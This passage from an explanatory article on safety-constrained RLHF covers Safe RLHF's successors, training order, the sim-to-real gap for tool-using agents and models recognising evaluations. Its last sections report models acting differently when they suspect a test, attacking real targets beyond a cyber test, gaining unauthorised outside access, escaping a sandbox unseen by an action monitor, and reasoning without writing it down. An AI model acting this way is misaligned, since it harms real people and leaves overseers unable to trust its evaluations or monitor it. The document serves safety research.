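By this rough calculation, the first reward model was close to its ceiling, and asking two questions raised the ceiling by five to seven points. The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Raters also discarded invalid pairs, so the real ceilings may be higher. Rater agreement also differs from the accuracy of a model trained on combined ratings.

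Dai and colleagues trained a language model on the overall preferences. Its helpfulness improved notably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The safety labels are more worrying than the rankings. The cost model misclassified about one reply in 23 in the first round and one in seven by the third, probably because later rounds included prompts from deliberate attacks, which produce less obvious failures. Putting a reply on the wrong side of zero can let harm through or block a useful answer.

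### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later methods mostly keep the two signals and change how training combines them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a constraint that should hold with high probability. This guarantee is about the cost model's average score, so it doesn't help much if the cost model is wrong about a kind of harm.

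Language models can also have the same problem as the delivery robot, whose policy was right on average over training but never at any single moment. This matters because developers deploy the last version of a model, not an average of all versions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates to both the model and the cost weight so that the last version converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty.

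*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model is writing, without changing its weights. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which would address the problem of safe replies offsetting harmful ones. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the separate ratings to prompts with images.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) infers both the reward and the constraints from examples of good behaviour and of bad behaviour, such as drinking a poisonous potion in a text game. In a small navigation test, the method reduced constraint violations when the dangerous areas moved.

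*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares its own method with Safe RLHF by how often each trained model beats the model it started from:

| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| Preference-based constraint inference | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

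The two constrained methods have almost the same average cost but differ by nearly six points in harmlessness, which is another reason not to rely on average cost alone.

Training on reward alone also made the model somewhat safer. The paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in language, unlike speed and collision avoidance in a robot. However, *BeaverTails* found no significant correlation between its helpfulness reward and its safety labels, and Dai and colleagues thought the two goals often conflict. Whether they do probably depends on the prompts, since they conflict when a user asks for help with a crime but not when a user asks for a recipe.

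As recently as August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* used reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF group as its test bed. Reusing these models makes results easier to compare, but several methods may then share the same errors about what is harmful.

### Training on one signal and then the other

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, or the other way round. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $g$ is a safety score and $\lambda$ its weight, the best policy for both signals together is

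$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta} .$$

Each signal multiplies the probability of a reply by its own factor, and the order doesn't matter. Training on reward applies the first factor, and then training that model on safety, with its reward-trained version as the new reference, applies the second.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a dangerous answer, a safe and useful one, or a refusal. Reward training multiplies their weights by 8, 4 and 1, which gives probabilities of 62%, 31% and 8%. Safety training then multiplies the weights by 1, 8 and 8, so the probabilities become 17%, 67% and 17%. Doing the safety training first gives the same result.

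SaGui's student had a very similar objective, with the safe guide as the reference policy. In both cases, the first signal affects later training only through a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy.

Wachi and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They started from the same model as Dai and colleagues and had GPT-4 judge the results. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They used different prompts for each test because they had noticed that using the same dangerous prompts for both overstates how helpful safe models are.

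Training for helpfulness and then safety made the model much more harmless and only slightly less helpful, and the resulting model beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The reverse order produced broadly comparable models, as the theorem predicts, but some settings left noticeable gaps that Wachi and colleagues couldn't fully explain. The two orders also used different values of $\beta$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

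The theorem assumes that each stage finds the exact best policy, but a real network can lose some of what it learned earlier. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model trained with DPO for helpfulness ranked 67.3% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, but only 57.4% after further training for harmlessness. When the model was trained for harmlessness first, its accuracy on harmlessness stayed at 95.9% after training for helpfulness, possibly because the harmlessness signal in that dataset was unusually strong.

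Other pairs of signals help each other. In the same experiments, a model trained only to follow instructions ranked 84.3% of honesty comparisons correctly.

Results for agents that carry out tasks are mixed too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains lasted through later helpfulness training, unlike the caution of the KUKA robot arm, which disappeared when the arm adapted to reward alone. But no order of training produced behaviour that was both safe and helpful, even though the training data included examples of it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the more common worry, that later training in reasoning weakens a model's earlier safety training and that the model can lose some reasoning ability when safety is restored. The order of training matters more in practice than in theory, and developers have to test for safety again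 after the last stage.

### The sim-to-real gap for agents that use tools

A language model that can send payments or delete files does real damage when it fails, so developers train and test it in simulated environments first. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that this is the same problem that roboticists have studied for years. They treat the simulation and the real system as two decision processes, and the gap is again the difference in a policy's performance between them. The two processes can differ in any of four parts. The accidents in the last column are hypothetical:

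| Part of the process | What the simulation may leave out | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, other languages, irrelevant text | The agent closes the wrong account |
| Action | Tools with similar or misleading names | The agent deletes records it meant to archive |
| Transition | Timeouts and incomplete responses | The agent repeats a payment that had already gone through |
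| Reward | Delays and fees | The agent chooses a tool with a hidden charge |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with agents that call software tools. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese when the software required English. All five models tested, from 2024 and 2025, made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so the rarity of a language can't fully explain the errors.

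These rates measure errors rather than accidents, and many invalid calls simply fail. Liu and colleagues propose a research agenda, and their example doesn't test whether safety training still works when an agent moves to real tools. Their main suggestion, domain randomization, should still help with ordinary differences between training tools and real ones. For example, an agent that has encountered timeouts in training is less likely to send a payment twice after a timeout.

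### When a model recognises the simulation

A major advantage of simulators is that accidents in them are harmless. A robot in a simulator responds to simulated friction and walls but cannot detect that its collisions harm nobody. A language model may infer that its mistakes in a simulation are harmless, and may therefore behave differently there than it would elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised this concern in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators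 were reading it.

The 96% figure doesn't say how much the model's behaviour changed. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 0.1% of episodes when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators will measure

$$0.96 \cdot 0.1\% + 0.04 \cdot 5\% \approx 0.3\% .$$

If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate is 5%, about 17 times higher. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would have no such gap, even if it suspected a test 96% of the time. Suspecting a test also doesn't mean the model can recognize one, because if it suspects a test in 96% of real tasks too, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real use.

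cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes the same distinction between recognising a test and acting differently in it. Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in related tests. As XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports, the dispute is whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

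Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. In an AISI cybersecurity test in 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the simulation can't explain all of its behaviour.

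Sometimes a model's mistaken belief comes from its developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A simulator can keep such agents' accidents from affecting outside systems only if its connections to the outside world are closed.

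AISI's figure weakens the inference from good behaviour in a simulation to good behaviour in use, but none of this proves that safety learned in simulation fails to transfer. The figure comes from a test of a trained model, not from an experiment that trained one model in recognisable simulations and another in realistic ones. The simulation lemma's bound would also be vacuous if a model could always tell the two environments apart, because the distributions of what it observes would hardly overlap and the error $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1.

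It also makes SQRL's assumption about coverage harder to meet. Training in simulations that the model recognises provides examples of safe behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Anthropic asks Claude, in its published principles, to act as if the consequences may be real. The model may well behave the same way outside these situations, but more training episodes of the same kind can't confirm that it does.

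Evaluators could look only at episodes in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If these make up 4% of episodes, evaluators would need to run 2,500 to collect 100, and the 100 might be unusual in other ways. They also can't be sure of identifying these episodes correctly, because models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

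Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model suspected that nothing was real. Good behaviour in a simulation needs supporting evidence from real use, where a monitor can stop an agent much as an action filter stops a robot. But when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from AISI's most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, but this test was also a simulation, so the refusals need supporting evidence from real use too.
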